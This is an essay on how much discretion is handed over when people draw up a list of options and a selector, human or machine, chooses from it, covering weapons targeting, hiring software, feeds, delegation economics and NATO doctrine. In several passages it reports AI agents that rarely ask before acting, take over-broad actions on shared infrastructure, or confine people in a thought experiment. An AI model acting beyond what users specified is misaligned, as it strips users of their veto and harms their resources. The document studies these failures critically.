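# When People Supply the List and a Machine Chooses: How Much Discretion Is Delegated

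## What a candidate list leaves to the one who chooses

In many decisions, one party draws up a set of options and another chooses one or more of them. A committee, for example, puts forward three names for a post and a minister appoints one. Computers now make the choice in settings as different as air strikes, recruitment and social media. How far the decision still belongs to the people who drew up the options depends on how much the options leave undecided, which can range from nothing to nearly everything that matters.

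In war, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes an operator who instructs such a weapon to find enemy vehicles that fit certain parameters. The weapon searches its zone, compares its sensor readings with the description and attacks a vehicle that matches. The operator chooses the kind of target, while the weapon determines which vehicle, and therefore which crew, is attacked and on which stretch of road.

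In hiring, an employer advertises a job, 1,000 people apply, and software ranks the applications and forwards 100 to a recruiter. No person reads the other 900. On social media, a woman chooses 300 accounts to follow. They publish 1,000 posts while she sleeps, and ranking software determines which ten she sees before she puts the phone down.

In each case, the candidate list is the set of options, and the selector is the person or machine that chooses from it. The selection rule is the criterion the selector uses to rank or pick candidates. Discretion is the selector's room to reach different outcomes without breaking its instructions.

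### The parts of the decision

Several people can shape this kind of decision. Someone writes the candidate list, and someone sets the selection rule. The person who sets the rule may be neither the list's author nor the person who uses the result. For example, an employer advertises a job, but a software vendor may have decided what makes an application rank highly. Someone also decides how many candidates go through and when, and someone may hold a veto over the selector's choice.

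The number and the timing can matter more than the description and the ranking rule. If the recruiter asks for 900 of 1,000 applications, the ranking rule excludes 100 people, but if she asks for ten, it excludes 990. An operator can give a weapon the same description and rule whether launching it over an empty road at night or over the same road on market day, when many more people are at risk.

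A veto applies only to what the selector puts forward. The recruiter can strike a name off the shortlist, but she cannot rescue an applicant whose form she never sees. The user also needs a chance to use the veto. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) gives the user that chance when it stops to ask before acting, but agents do this less often than one might hope. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, found that when the limits of a task were unclear, agents rarely asked for clarification and complied with those limits less. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), one model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs inside its maker's own harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), but in only 10.5% inside another harness, OpenCode. The model was the same in both, so the people who built the harness had a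 large influence on whether the user got a veto.

The candidates one selector picks often become the list for the next. In Sari's description of military targeting, staff narrow a pool of candidates in stages, repeatedly applying political, operational and legal criteria, until they approve some for attack. Recruitment also has stages, and a different selector may make the choice at each.

### Named lists and category lists

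A commander who hands over the coordinates of twelve buildings has written a named list. She has identified each building and can look it up. If she instead writes "enemy tanks in this area", she has written a category list. She has supplied a description but has not seen the tanks that will match it, and there may be none or forty.

With a category list, the selector must first work out what belongs on it, and can make mistakes before choosing among the members. It might, for example, take an ambulance for an army truck because the two share a chassis. Sari points out that the phrase "target selection" is unclear about which steps it covers. It may include both the operator's choice of a category and the weapon's search for an instance, in which case people and machine share the selection. Or it may include only the search, in which case selection is fully automated, but only because the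 definition leaves out the operator's contribution.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, naming the exact resource removed the ambiguity that software agents were worst at resolving. The paper tested them on incomplete instructions for running and deploying software. The main source of trouble was a target the user had not specified, which led agents to act on the wrong resource or on more resources than the user meant. Loose wording about what to do did less damage, because an agent could recover the meaning as long as only one target fitted. On infrastructure that many services share, such as deployment and traffic controls, the rate of over-broad action reached 60–77%.

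Many lists mix names and categories. The woman with the phone has named 300 accounts, but the posts come from a category, "whatever these accounts publish". The employer's pool begins as a category, "anyone who applies by Friday". By the time the software ranks it, the pool is in form a named list of 1,000 people, but if nobody has read the applications, the employer knows little more about the applicants than the advertisement implied.

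### The sergeant's discretion

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion", which help describe how much room instructions leave. In one weak sense, a person has discretion when applying a standard takes judgement. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has this kind, since it may be hard to tell who they are. In another weak sense, officials have discretion when nobody above them can reverse their decision, as with a baseball umpire whose call at second base the head umpire may not overrule. In the strong sense, a person has discretion when the order sets no standard for the choice, as when a lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes.

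Even when the sergeant has strong discretion, his men may complain that he chose stupidly or out of spite, but not that he disobeyed. Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it, so he thought it always makes sense to ask which standards someone has discretion under.

An employer who says "send us the best hundred" delegates as much discretion when a program ranks the applications as when a human screener does. Many shortlists would satisfy that instruction, and whoever wrote or trained the program decided in advance how it would choose among them. A program with fixed code may return the same shortlist every time it runs on the same applications, so it has no discretion relative to its code, but the employer's instruction still left the choice open.

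Dworkin rejected the view that judges have strong discretion wherever legal rules don't settle a case. He held that principles still bind judges in these hard cases, so they must find the right answer rather than invent one. The same disagreement can arise over any vague instruction. A sergeant told to pick the "most experienced" men may be free to choose among the doubtful cases, or he may still have to find the man the lieutenant would have wanted.

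### Picking and choosing

A selector with room to choose may or may not have a reason for the option it takes. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished these cases in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". On their account, people choose when the taking of one option is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", a definition quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*. They pick when they have no such preference. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of someone who may take one candy from a bowl of apparently identical ones and would rather have one than none. Leibniz held that no choice is possible among absolutely indifferent things, and he was right on this definition of choosing, but the person can still pick a candy. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons don't single out an option falls back on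 some causal process unrelated to reasons, and picking calls for a different kind of justification from choosing.

A sergeant who may take any five men can choose among them, by letting the tired ones rest, or he can just take the five nearest the door.

Ullmann-Margalit warns that picking need not be trivial. A prisoner in front of two identical doors, one of which leads out, can only pick, though his life depends on it. The situation is symmetrical only because he doesn't know where each door leads. Machines can easily end up in the same position. Suppose a weapon's selection rule scores two trucks equally and the weapon attacks whichever its sensor detected first. If one truck is in a field and the other is outside a clinic, and the rule doesn't account for clinics, the weapon merely picks between them, while a soldier who knew about the clinic would have a reason to choose one over the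 other.

In other cases, there are good reasons for each option, but weighing them does not settle the choice. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) deals with these hard cases. For example, one applicant has the better degree and another has ten more years in the trade. Neither is clearly better, and they are not interchangeable. A ranking program still computes a score for each, perhaps 0.81 and 0.79, and the recruiter who reads the shortlist cannot tell that this was a hard case.

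### Counting the possible selections

The crudest measure of discretion is the number of selections that the instructions allow. If the selector must choose *k* candidates from a list of *n*, and order does not matter, that number is C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!). Its base-2 logarithm gives the discretion in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two options.

| Instruction | Possible selections | Bits |
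|---|---|---|
| One from 3 | 3 | 1.58 |
| One from 10 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Any 5 from 30 | 142,506 | 17.1 |
| 100 from 1,000 | about 6 × 10¹³⁹ | about 464 |
| 1,000 from 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

A minister choosing one of three names has 1.58 bits of discretion, and software that shortlists 100 of 1,000 applicants has about 464. If the software is told to take all 1,000, it can choose only the order. For a weapon working through a list of targets, the order may matter little or a great deal, depending on whether the targets can move. For a feed, the order is nearly all that matters. Software that will eventually show all 1,000 posts has zero bits of discretion over which posts to include, but it can order them in 1,000! ways, which is about 8,529 bits. A reader who stops after ten posts sees only a small part of that ordering, so the better count for her is the number of ordered sets of ten, which comes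 to 99.6 bits.

Whoever fixes *k*, the number of targets to be selected, also holds part of the discretion. A selector that must attack exactly one of ten targets has 3.32 bits of discretion. If it may attack any number of them, including none, it has 1,024 possible selections, or ten bits.

The same count measures the discretion in the sergeant's two orders. With thirty men in the platoon, "any five you like" leaves him 17.1 bits. "The five most experienced" leaves him zero if the service records rank the men clearly. If the records determine four of the five but three men have an arguable claim to the last place, he has 1.58 bits, the same as the minister.

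This measure of how much somebody has handed over has obvious weaknesses. It needs a value for *n*, which the author of a category list does not have until the selector has finished looking. It gives full weight to shortlists that no reasonable recruiter would draw up. It also does not fall when the selector becomes predictable, which surprises people but is correct, because a sergeant who always picks his friends has as much discretion as one who draws lots. The worst weakness is that it treats all differences between selections as equal.

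### The stakes within the list

Suppose an attacker must strike one target from a list of ten. On the first list, a strike on any target would kill one civilian. On the second, a strike on any of nine targets would kill one civilian, and a strike on the tenth would kill sixty. The count is 3.32 bits for both lists. The stakes within the list are the difference in moral value between the best and worst selections it permits. If the targets are otherwise alike, the stakes are 0 on the first list and 59 lives on the second.

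The attacker could choose at random from the first list without making any difference to civilians. Choosing at random from the second would kill 6.9 people on average, while a careful selector would kill one. This difference is one way to explain the legal duty to choose the less harmful of comparable targets. A choice among many possible selections can also matter very little. Specifying which 100 candies to take from a bowl of 1,000 identical ones requires 464 bits, but the choice has no consequences.

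Low stakes within a list don't show that the list is acceptable. If striking any target on it would kill sixty civilians, the stakes within the list are zero. They are also zero if the order is to strike all ten targets on the second list, because 69 civilians die whatever the selector does. In these cases, whoever wrote the list or fixed the number of targets to strike has already made the moral decision.

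The same measure distinguishes between acts that a single permission covers. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, uses the instruction to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. An agent can follow it by moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or by deleting it permanently. Choosing between the two takes one bit, and how much the choice matters depends on whether anyone will want the file again. Agents do not reliably track this sort of difference. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, they barely adjusted their behaviour to how much damage a mistake could do.

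Any figure for the stakes depends on someone's values. Counting civilian deaths is one of the least controversial measures, but a commander will still object that the ten targets differ in military worth, so the strike that kills the fewest civilians may also achieve the least. In hiring, an employer may see hardly any difference between two shortlists of a hundred competent people, but the choice between them could decide whether an applicant who appears on only one gets a job. A feed may have one best ordering for the reader's enjoyment, another for the company's advertising income and a third for the quality of public debate. There is no neutral figure for the stakes in such a list, so anyone who states them has to say whose they are. When the selector's values differ from those of the list's author, the author has a reason to shorten the list. Economists have studied this problem as delegation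 to a biased agent.

The measure also depends only on the two extremes, so a list with one dreadful option that no selector would take has the same stakes as a list where the selector takes that option half the time. Someone has to estimate the consequences beforehand, often from the same poor information that made the selection difficult.

### Swapping the selector

Counts and stakes describe what could happen. To learn how a selector uses its discretion, one can run a fixed-list comparison, which means keeping the list unchanged, swapping the selector or its rule, and observing how much the outcomes change. For example, an employer could run the same 1,000 applications through two ranking programs and compare the shortlists. Two shortlists of 100 drawn at random would share ten names on average. If the programs' shortlists share 95 names, the choice of program hardly matters for that pool,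 but if they share 30, it determines whether the other 70 people on each list are shortlisted.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, in effect ran a very large comparison of this kind, with only two candidates on each list. They took pairs of chatbot answers from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which human annotators had marked the better answer, and had several AI models judge the same pairs. They also had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 written principles favoured, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty. This sorted the pairs into three kinds. Under consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, so the annotator has no discretion. Under conflict, at least two principles favour different answers, and the annotator has to weigh them. Under indifference, no principle favours either answer, and the annotator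 is completely free to choose, much like the sergeant who may take anyone.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and the selectors resolved those conflicts differently. Buyl and colleagues inferred from each selector's decisions how it ranked the principles, then measured the distance between rankings on a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means reversed. On HH-RLHF, two reward models (programs that score answers), both trained on the human judgements, were 14% and 21% away from the human ranking. General-purpose models were further away, at 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. More troubling, human annotators went against a consensus of the principles in 28.9% of the consensus cases where they stated a preference. Some of that may be due to GPT-4o misreading the principles, since its opinion alone was treated as the truth about what each one required.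 But the result does mean that selectors can have a good deal of discretion in practice even where a list of principles formally leaves them none.

### When a fixed rule removes discretion

The natural remedy for too much discretion is a fixed selection rule. When the sergeant is ordered to take the most experienced men, he has discretion only where the records don't settle who they are. A rule that decides the easy cases but not the hard ones leaves the selector free where its choice is most likely to matter.

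AI developers have run into this with the written specifications that govern their models' behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote several hundred thousand requests that force a model to trade one value against another, and compared the responses of twelve models. Five of the models came from OpenAI and fell under the same published specification, so the rules stayed fixed while the model choosing the response changed. These five still diverged sharply on more than 26,000 requests. In a sample of 1,000 of those requests, all five responses passed a check against the specification 17.9% of the time. These are cases of discretion in the exact sense, because the responses differed without breaking the specification. The requests were deliberately awkward, so the figures are a poor guide to how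 often ordinary users would meet such a case.

Checking compliance also required interpretation. Three AI models served as judges, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the same principles. If competent judges cannot agree on whether a selection breaks the rule, the limits of the selector's discretion are unclear.

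*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one selector reads the same rule in two ways. GPT-4 was put in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and otherwise require it to obey them. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. Both decisions have a basis in the laws.

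He and colleagues then tried two remedies. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as a legislature or agency might, and they told the models which method of interpretation to use, as courts do with their canons. On 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, both made a panel of AI judges significantly more consistent. Consistency is worth having, but a panel can agree on a bad reading. And a drafter who removes an ambiguity decides a hard case, which moves that discretion from the selector to the drafter.

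Fixed-list comparisons have limits. The result depends on which selectors are compared, and two programs trained on the same data may agree for that reason alone. The result also applies only to the list tested. Almost any two rankers will look alike on a pool of a hundred outstanding applicants and 900 hopeless ones. Some of the variation may be noise, which the tester can check by running the same selector twice. A difference between shortlists does not show which is better. Deciding that requires a judgment about the stakes, which depends on somebody's values.

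Category lists cause the most trouble here, because the comparison needs a list that doesn't change. An employer can keep the 1,000 applications and rank them again next month. But after an autonomous weapon strikes one truck, the trucks it passed over drive on, and the only record of them is whatever the weapon's sensors stored.

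## Economic models of choosing from a restricted menu

An author can guard against a biased selector by shortening the list, since the selector cannot misuse an option that isn't there. But she may also remove the option she would have wanted if she had known what the selector knows. Economists call this tradeoff the delegation problem, and some of their models can be used to calculate exactly how short the list should be.

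### Holmström's model

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 book chapter. A principal has the authority to decide, but the best action depends on the state of the world, which only an agent observes. The principal announces a set of permitted actions (the candidate list), and the agent (the selector) takes the one he likes best, given the state. She cannot pay him to choose well, so the permitted set is her only influence over him.

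Asking the agent to report the state would not help. If the principal promises a particular action for each report, the agent will report whichever state brings the action he wants, so the promise works as a menu.

Holmström mostly considered permitted sets that form an interval, such as any budget between $1 million and $5 million. For these sets, he showed that the principal should allow a wider interval to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. Later writers called this the ally principle. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace a line of research in economics and computer science back to his model.

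### The standard case, worked through

Suppose a baker lets her supplier's software order flour each week. The bakery's need, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 tonne. The software can work out θ from sales data, but the baker cannot. If the order is *a*, her loss is (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The supplier profits from big orders, so it has set the software to aim for θ + *b*, where *b* is the bias.

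If the baker sets no limit, she loses *b*² every week. If she does not delegate at all, her best fixed order is half a tonne, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. She can also set a cap, *c*. The software then orders θ + *b* when that is below the cap, which costs her *b*², and orders exactly *c* otherwise, which costs her (*c* − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives an expected loss of

L(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3.

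The slope of this function is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. With that cap, the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

This cap is best because it equals the order the baker would place herself if she knew only that the need was high enough for the cap to bind. The cap binds when the need is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and the average need in those weeks is 1 − *b*. The formula holds for *b* up to 1/2. Beyond that, she does best to order half a tonne every week and ignore the software.

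| Bias *b* | Best cap | Weeks in which the cap binds | Loss with no limit | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A menu adds little when the agent is nearly aligned, but its benefit grows with his bias, *b*. The cap removes a fraction 4*b*/3 of the loss from unlimited delegation, which is 13% at a bias of 0.1 and 53% at 0.4. But at 0.4, the baker could get most of that benefit by ignoring the software. The cap has the biggest advantage over both unlimited delegation and ignoring the software at a bias of about 0.29, where those two alternatives are equally bad.

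Melumad and Shibano first calculated the best permitted sets for quadratic losses and a uniform state in 1991. According to a 2008 draft of Armstrong and Vickers's *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Melumad and Shibano found that an interval is best when the two parties' ideal actions respond similarly to the state, but that a menu with gaps can be better when they respond differently. According to *Delegation Theory and Trade Authority*, a cap remains best for a small upward bias even if the state is not uniform, as long as higher states are at least as likely as lower ones.

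Other changes to the model affect the menu more. If the agent has to make an effort to learn the state, removing the middle options can be worthwhile because a wrong guess then hurts him more. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, show that under standard conditions the principal should offer a larger menu to an agent with better outside options. In the flour example, any outside option would belong to the supplier rather than its software.

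### Options that only the agent can see

Holmström's principal knows every possible action and is uncertain only about the state, whereas a person who writes a category list doesn't know which candidates exist. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) analyses this second case. The principal doesn't know which projects are available to the agent. She announces which kinds she permits, he picks a project, and she can verify that it is of a permitted kind.

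Merger control shows why a regulator might restrict the choices she leaves to a firm. Suppose a firm could propose merger A, which would gain it $10 million and cost consumers $4 million, or merger B, which would gain it $3 million and consumers $5 million. If the regulator permits every merger with a positive total, the firm will propose A, which is worth $6 million overall. If she permits only mergers that do not harm consumers, it will propose B, which is worth $8 million. But when A is the only merger available, she blocks it under the stricter rule, and society forgoes the $6 million.

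In their draft, Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit her. If she values a project only slightly above zero, she loses almost nothing by forbidding it, and doing so may push the agent towards one she values much more. She should set the highest standard for the projects he likes best, because he would pass over more alternatives to get them.

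Under fairly general conditions, the principal should permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from, because he is then more likely to have one that suits her. By this reasoning, she should give a tighter description to software that searches a million candidates than to a clerk who looks through ten. But if the agent must work to find projects, the principal may permit some that harm her, to give him a reason to keep looking.

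### When the principal can check the proposal

The best permission rule can be complicated, so Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much a principal loses by using a simple one. Their agent draws *n* options independently from the same distribution and proposes one. The principal sees what that option is worth to her and accepts it if the value reaches a threshold she announced beforehand. Some threshold gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by seeing all *n* options and taking her favourite, however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers.

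The proof has the principal set the threshold *t* so that, leaving ties aside, there is an even chance that at least one option reaches it. She therefore gets at least *t* half the time, which contributes *t*/2 to her average. She also gets any excess over *t*. For each option, there is at least an even chance that none of the others reaches the threshold. In that case, the agent must propose that option if it qualifies, or get nothing accepted. So she gets at least half of the expected excess, summed over all the options. Her favourite is worth at most *t* plus the full sum on average, so she gets at least half its average value.

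The guarantee improves to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, under stronger assumptions: the options are independent and identically distributed, an option's value to the principal is independent of its value to the agent, and no single value has a positive probability. If the principal can also see how much the agent values the proposal, she can hold the proposals he values more to a higher standard, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

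These are worst-case figures, and a principal will often do better. Suppose there are ten options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers. On average, her favourite is worth 0.91 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 0.50. If she sets a threshold of 0.7, she gets 0.83 on average.

### When she can only rule options in or out

Many list-writers cannot check the value of what the selector proposes. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a principal who must approve or forbid each option beforehand and then accept whatever the agent picks from the menu. Of these models, this is the closest to a candidate list, especially a named list. Each option has a value that both parties share but only the agent observes, plus a fixed bias that the principal knows. In one example, a firm lets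 an operator choose a machine. The operator knows which machine is best for the job but doesn't pay for it, so the bias is the price.

A threshold menu permits every option whose bias is at or below some limit, in this example a budget. If the options' values are independent, the best threshold menu gives the principal at least a third of the expected value of the best possible menu. With *n* options, there are at most *n* threshold menus to compare, but finding the best menu of any kind is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on long lists.

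That third is measured against the best fixed menu. Kleinberg and Kleinberg compare their principal with one who sees everything, and Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that no fixed menu can guarantee a constant share of what such a principal would get. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1% chance of being worth almost 1 and otherwise worth nothing, and the agent's bias rises by 1 from each option to the next, so the agent always takes the highest-numbered option on the menu, whatever the values are. The principal gets about 0.01 on average from any menu, while someone who saw the values would get about 0.63.

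The difference between half and a third therefore matters much less than the difference in what the principal can check. A guarantee of a third of the best menu's value can be worth very little when every menu is bad.

### Paying to check

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an intermediate case in which the agent may lie about the value of his proposal, but the principal can pay to inspect it, or any other option, before deciding. She still cannot guarantee herself any fixed fraction of what she would get if she could inspect every option for free.

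Neither searching alone nor inspecting a single proposal from the agent is reliable for the principal. If one option in a hundred is valuable, the agent can point to it, and she pays for one inspection instead of the dozens she might need alone. But if inspection is very expensive, she does better to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it. When consulting the agent is free, she can estimate beforehand whether to inspect his one proposal or choose without inspecting. The better of these two policies gives her at least a third of what the best available mechanism would, and half if all inspections cost the same. It is not yet known whether any such guarantee exists when consulting the agent has a moderately large cost.

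A recruiter who reads each application on a machine's shortlist spends time and effort inspecting candidates. If she stops reading them, she is back in the position of the principal in Khodabakhsh and colleagues' model, and her only influence is through how she wrote the list.

### Without knowing the odds

The baker's cap depended on every level of need being equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quadratic losses and the constant bias but assumes that the principal has no idea how likely each state is and tries to minimise her loss in the worst one. For a bias up to 1/2, no fixed menu has a smaller worst-case loss than unlimited delegation, whose loss is *b*². The cap at 1 − *b* has the same worst-case loss, so it lowers only the baker's average loss.

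Choosing the menu at random improves the worst case. In one of the paper's examples, where the bias is 1/2, the principal fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. Her largest expected loss in any state falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, because the two menus lead to large losses in different states.

The best rule always permits one low default action and forbids a range just above it. Beyond that gap, it may permit an interval with random endpoints. For a bias of 0.4, the default is 0.355 and the gap extends to at least 0.445, which stops the agent from choosing 0.4, the action he wants in the lowest state. This rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.16 to 0.126. For a bias of 0.1, the improvement is only about one part in 8,000, so here too restrictions matter little when the agent is nearly aligned.

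In *Random Cap* (2026), another study of robust delegation, the best rule is a cap drawn at random, but this result depends on assuming quadratic losses and a constant bias. A random menu may also be hard to defend in practice, since an applicant who lost a job because the employer drew the stricter menu that week would have grounds to complain.

### What counts as a bias in a machine

These results apply to any selector that takes the permitted option ranking highest on a scale other than the principal's, whether or not the selector has desires. A ranking program works this way, with its score in place of the agent's payoff. The bias of a selection rule is the systematic difference between what the rule selects and what the principal would select with the same information. The best cap is the same whether the bias comes from a commercial motive, like the flour supplier's, or from a mistake,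 such as training the software on sales from a holiday week.

When options differ in kind rather than amount, the selector can have a different bias for each one, as in Khodabakhsh and colleagues' model. For instance, a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement favours posts that attract more clicks than their value to the reader warrants. An employer could estimate such biases with a fixed-list comparison in which she is the second selector. She would make her own picks from a sample of applications and look for a pattern in how they differ from the machine's.

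A cap alone helps little when the software's errors are random. Suppose the flour software orders 0.1 tonnes too much in a random half of all weeks and 0.1 tonnes too little in the other half. With no limit the loss is still 0.0100, but the best cap reduces it only to 0.0093, because a cap does not correct orders that are too small. The baker would also need a minimum order to correct those.

The machine also needs to be given the menu before it chooses. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the agent looks for an option that will pass the principal's threshold. A program that proposes its top-scoring option without first applying the threshold will often propose one that fails. In the example with ten options and a threshold of 0.7, the principal would reject 70% of the program's proposals and get 0.26 on average, about half of what she would get by accepting everything. Vetoing the program's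 final choice is therefore a poor substitute for having it apply the restriction before it ranks the options.

The assumption of constant bias probably fits machines worst. A program may judge conventional careers well and unusual ones badly, so its bias depends on information the employer lacks. The formula for the cap does not cover this case, in which the best menu may have gaps.

### Misjudging the bias or the list

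The baker may also be wrong about the size of the bias. Suppose she believes it is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but it is really 0.4. Her expected loss is 0.1017, which is worse than the 0.0833 from never using the software. Overestimating the bias also increases her loss. If she sets the cap at 0.6 when the bias is really 0.1, her expected loss is 0.0267, about three times the loss with the right cap and well over the 0.0100 with no cap.

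*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* shows that when the principal doesn't know an agent's bias, a single cap for every agent is best if her utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors hurt her disproportionately. Otherwise, she should let agents choose between a cap and a menu that allows more extreme actions but forbids intermediate ones. If she knows only an upper limit on the bias and cares about the worst case, she should use the rule for the largest possible bias, as He, Li and colleagues show. A principal who cares about her average loss should be more careful with that advice, because preparing for a bias much larger than the real one can be a mistake, as it was in the baker's second case.

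Mistakes about the list can do as much damage. Kleinberg and Kleinberg point out that their threshold depends on how many options the agent examines, and knowing that number seems to matter more than knowing how much he likes his proposal. Suppose the principal expects 100 options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's tastes are again unrelated to hers. A threshold of 0.95 would give her an average of 0.97. If there are only ten options, nothing qualifies about 60% of the time, and her average falls to 0.39, below the 0.5 she would get by accepting anything.

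The danger of a fixed menu is an option that the principal wrongly left on it. The agent takes whichever option it ranks highest, so it can choose one with a large bias every time, however carefully the principal vetted the rest. The agent may also have an option that she cannot forbid. Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that if the value of that option is uncertain, threshold menus no longer guarantee any constant share of what the best menu would achieve. For an AI agent working on a user's computer, such an option could be an action that the user did not think to block.

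## How the law of targeting divides selection between people and weapons

Armed forces try to rule out the wrong targets before anyone attacks. In an air campaign, these might include a hospital, or a barracks that became a shelter last month. For planned strikes, NATO uses deliberate targeting, in which a candidate target passes from one list to the next and has to meet a new test each time. Sari sets out the stages from NATO's 2021 doctrine.

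### NATO's lists

Selection starts when the North Atlantic Council, on which the member states sit, approves target sets, which are broad categories such as ground forces or electric power. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, explains that a commander must ask the Council before attacking anything outside these sets, and that the Council's approval of a set does not make everything in it lawful to attack. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then issues guidance, which includes what to keep off limits. After that, staff look for individual targets in the approved sets and take them through the following stages.

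| Stage | Who applies the test | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence staff and targeting officers, with legal advisers | What is it, where is it, and how much does it matter to the enemy? | Candidate Target List |
| Quality control | Intelligence reviewers | Is the intelligence accurate and current, and are its sources credible? | Candidate ready for validation, or not |
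| Validation | Target Validation Board | Is it a lawful military objective, and do the rules of engagement allow an attack? | Joint Target List, Restricted Target List or No-Strike List |
| Nomination and ranking | Joint and component staffs | Which targets best serve the commander's aims, with which weapons, and at what risk to civilians? | Proposed order of priority |
| Approval | Joint force commander | Do the operational and legal grounds still hold? | Joint Prioritized Target List |
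| Positive identification | The crew or unit making the attack | Is this object the validated target? | Attack, or hold fire |

The Joint Target List holds validated targets awaiting nomination. Targets on the Restricted Target List are also lawful, but the commander has limited what forces may do to them. The No-Strike List covers things that may be illegal to attack. The Joint Prioritized Target List is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage the targets on it.

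That last list is fully a named list, since staff have located every item and compiled a folder on it. A pilot ordered to strike one building has zero bits of discretion over the target. Positive identification lets her veto the strike if the building in front of her is not the one in the folder.

Most selection happens well before the pilot takes off. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and concluded that intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90% of targeting. The phases of targeting overlap, and the guidance from above is sometimes vague. Under doctrine, staff choose a target and then match a weapon to it, but Roorda notes that when weapons are scarce, staff quite often pick targets to suit the weapons they have.

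### When there is no time for the lists

Some targets appear too late for this process. Staff may not have known that a rocket launcher existed, or may have lost track of it. If the launcher requires an immediate response, NATO uses dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

Dynamic targeting uses the same criteria as planned targeting, but fewer people apply them, in less time. At the "target" step, the person who can approve the engagement makes a single decision covering the judgements that the planned cycle splits between the validation board and the joint force commander. That person often works in the same cell as those tracking the launcher. According to American doctrine from 2018, staff may know such targets in less detail than planned ones. However, the trackers follow the launcher continuously until the strike, whereas weeks can pass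 between the validation of a planned target and the attack. Continuous tracking makes them less likely to lose the launcher and hit something else.

Roorda separates targets like "enemy vehicle X at location Y" from targets that staff know only as members of an approved set, like "enemy vehicles of a certain type". The first is an entry on a named list and the second is a category list. In dynamic targeting, a person selects a particular vehicle from the category before anyone fires, but an autonomous weapon makes that selection itself.

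### The American dividing line

United States policy classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself after activation, and semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts semi-autonomous ones.

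The word "groups" blurs the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Suppose an operator watches ten tanks on a road and sends a weapon to destroy any one of them. She has selected a specific group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, yet it has 3.32 bits of discretion. With forty tanks it would have 5.32. A weapon that searches a valley for a certain kind of radar is autonomous, even if the valley contains only one such radar and the weapon can only choose whether to attack it. The definition depends on who picked the candidates, so it is a poor guide to how much choice is left to the weapon.

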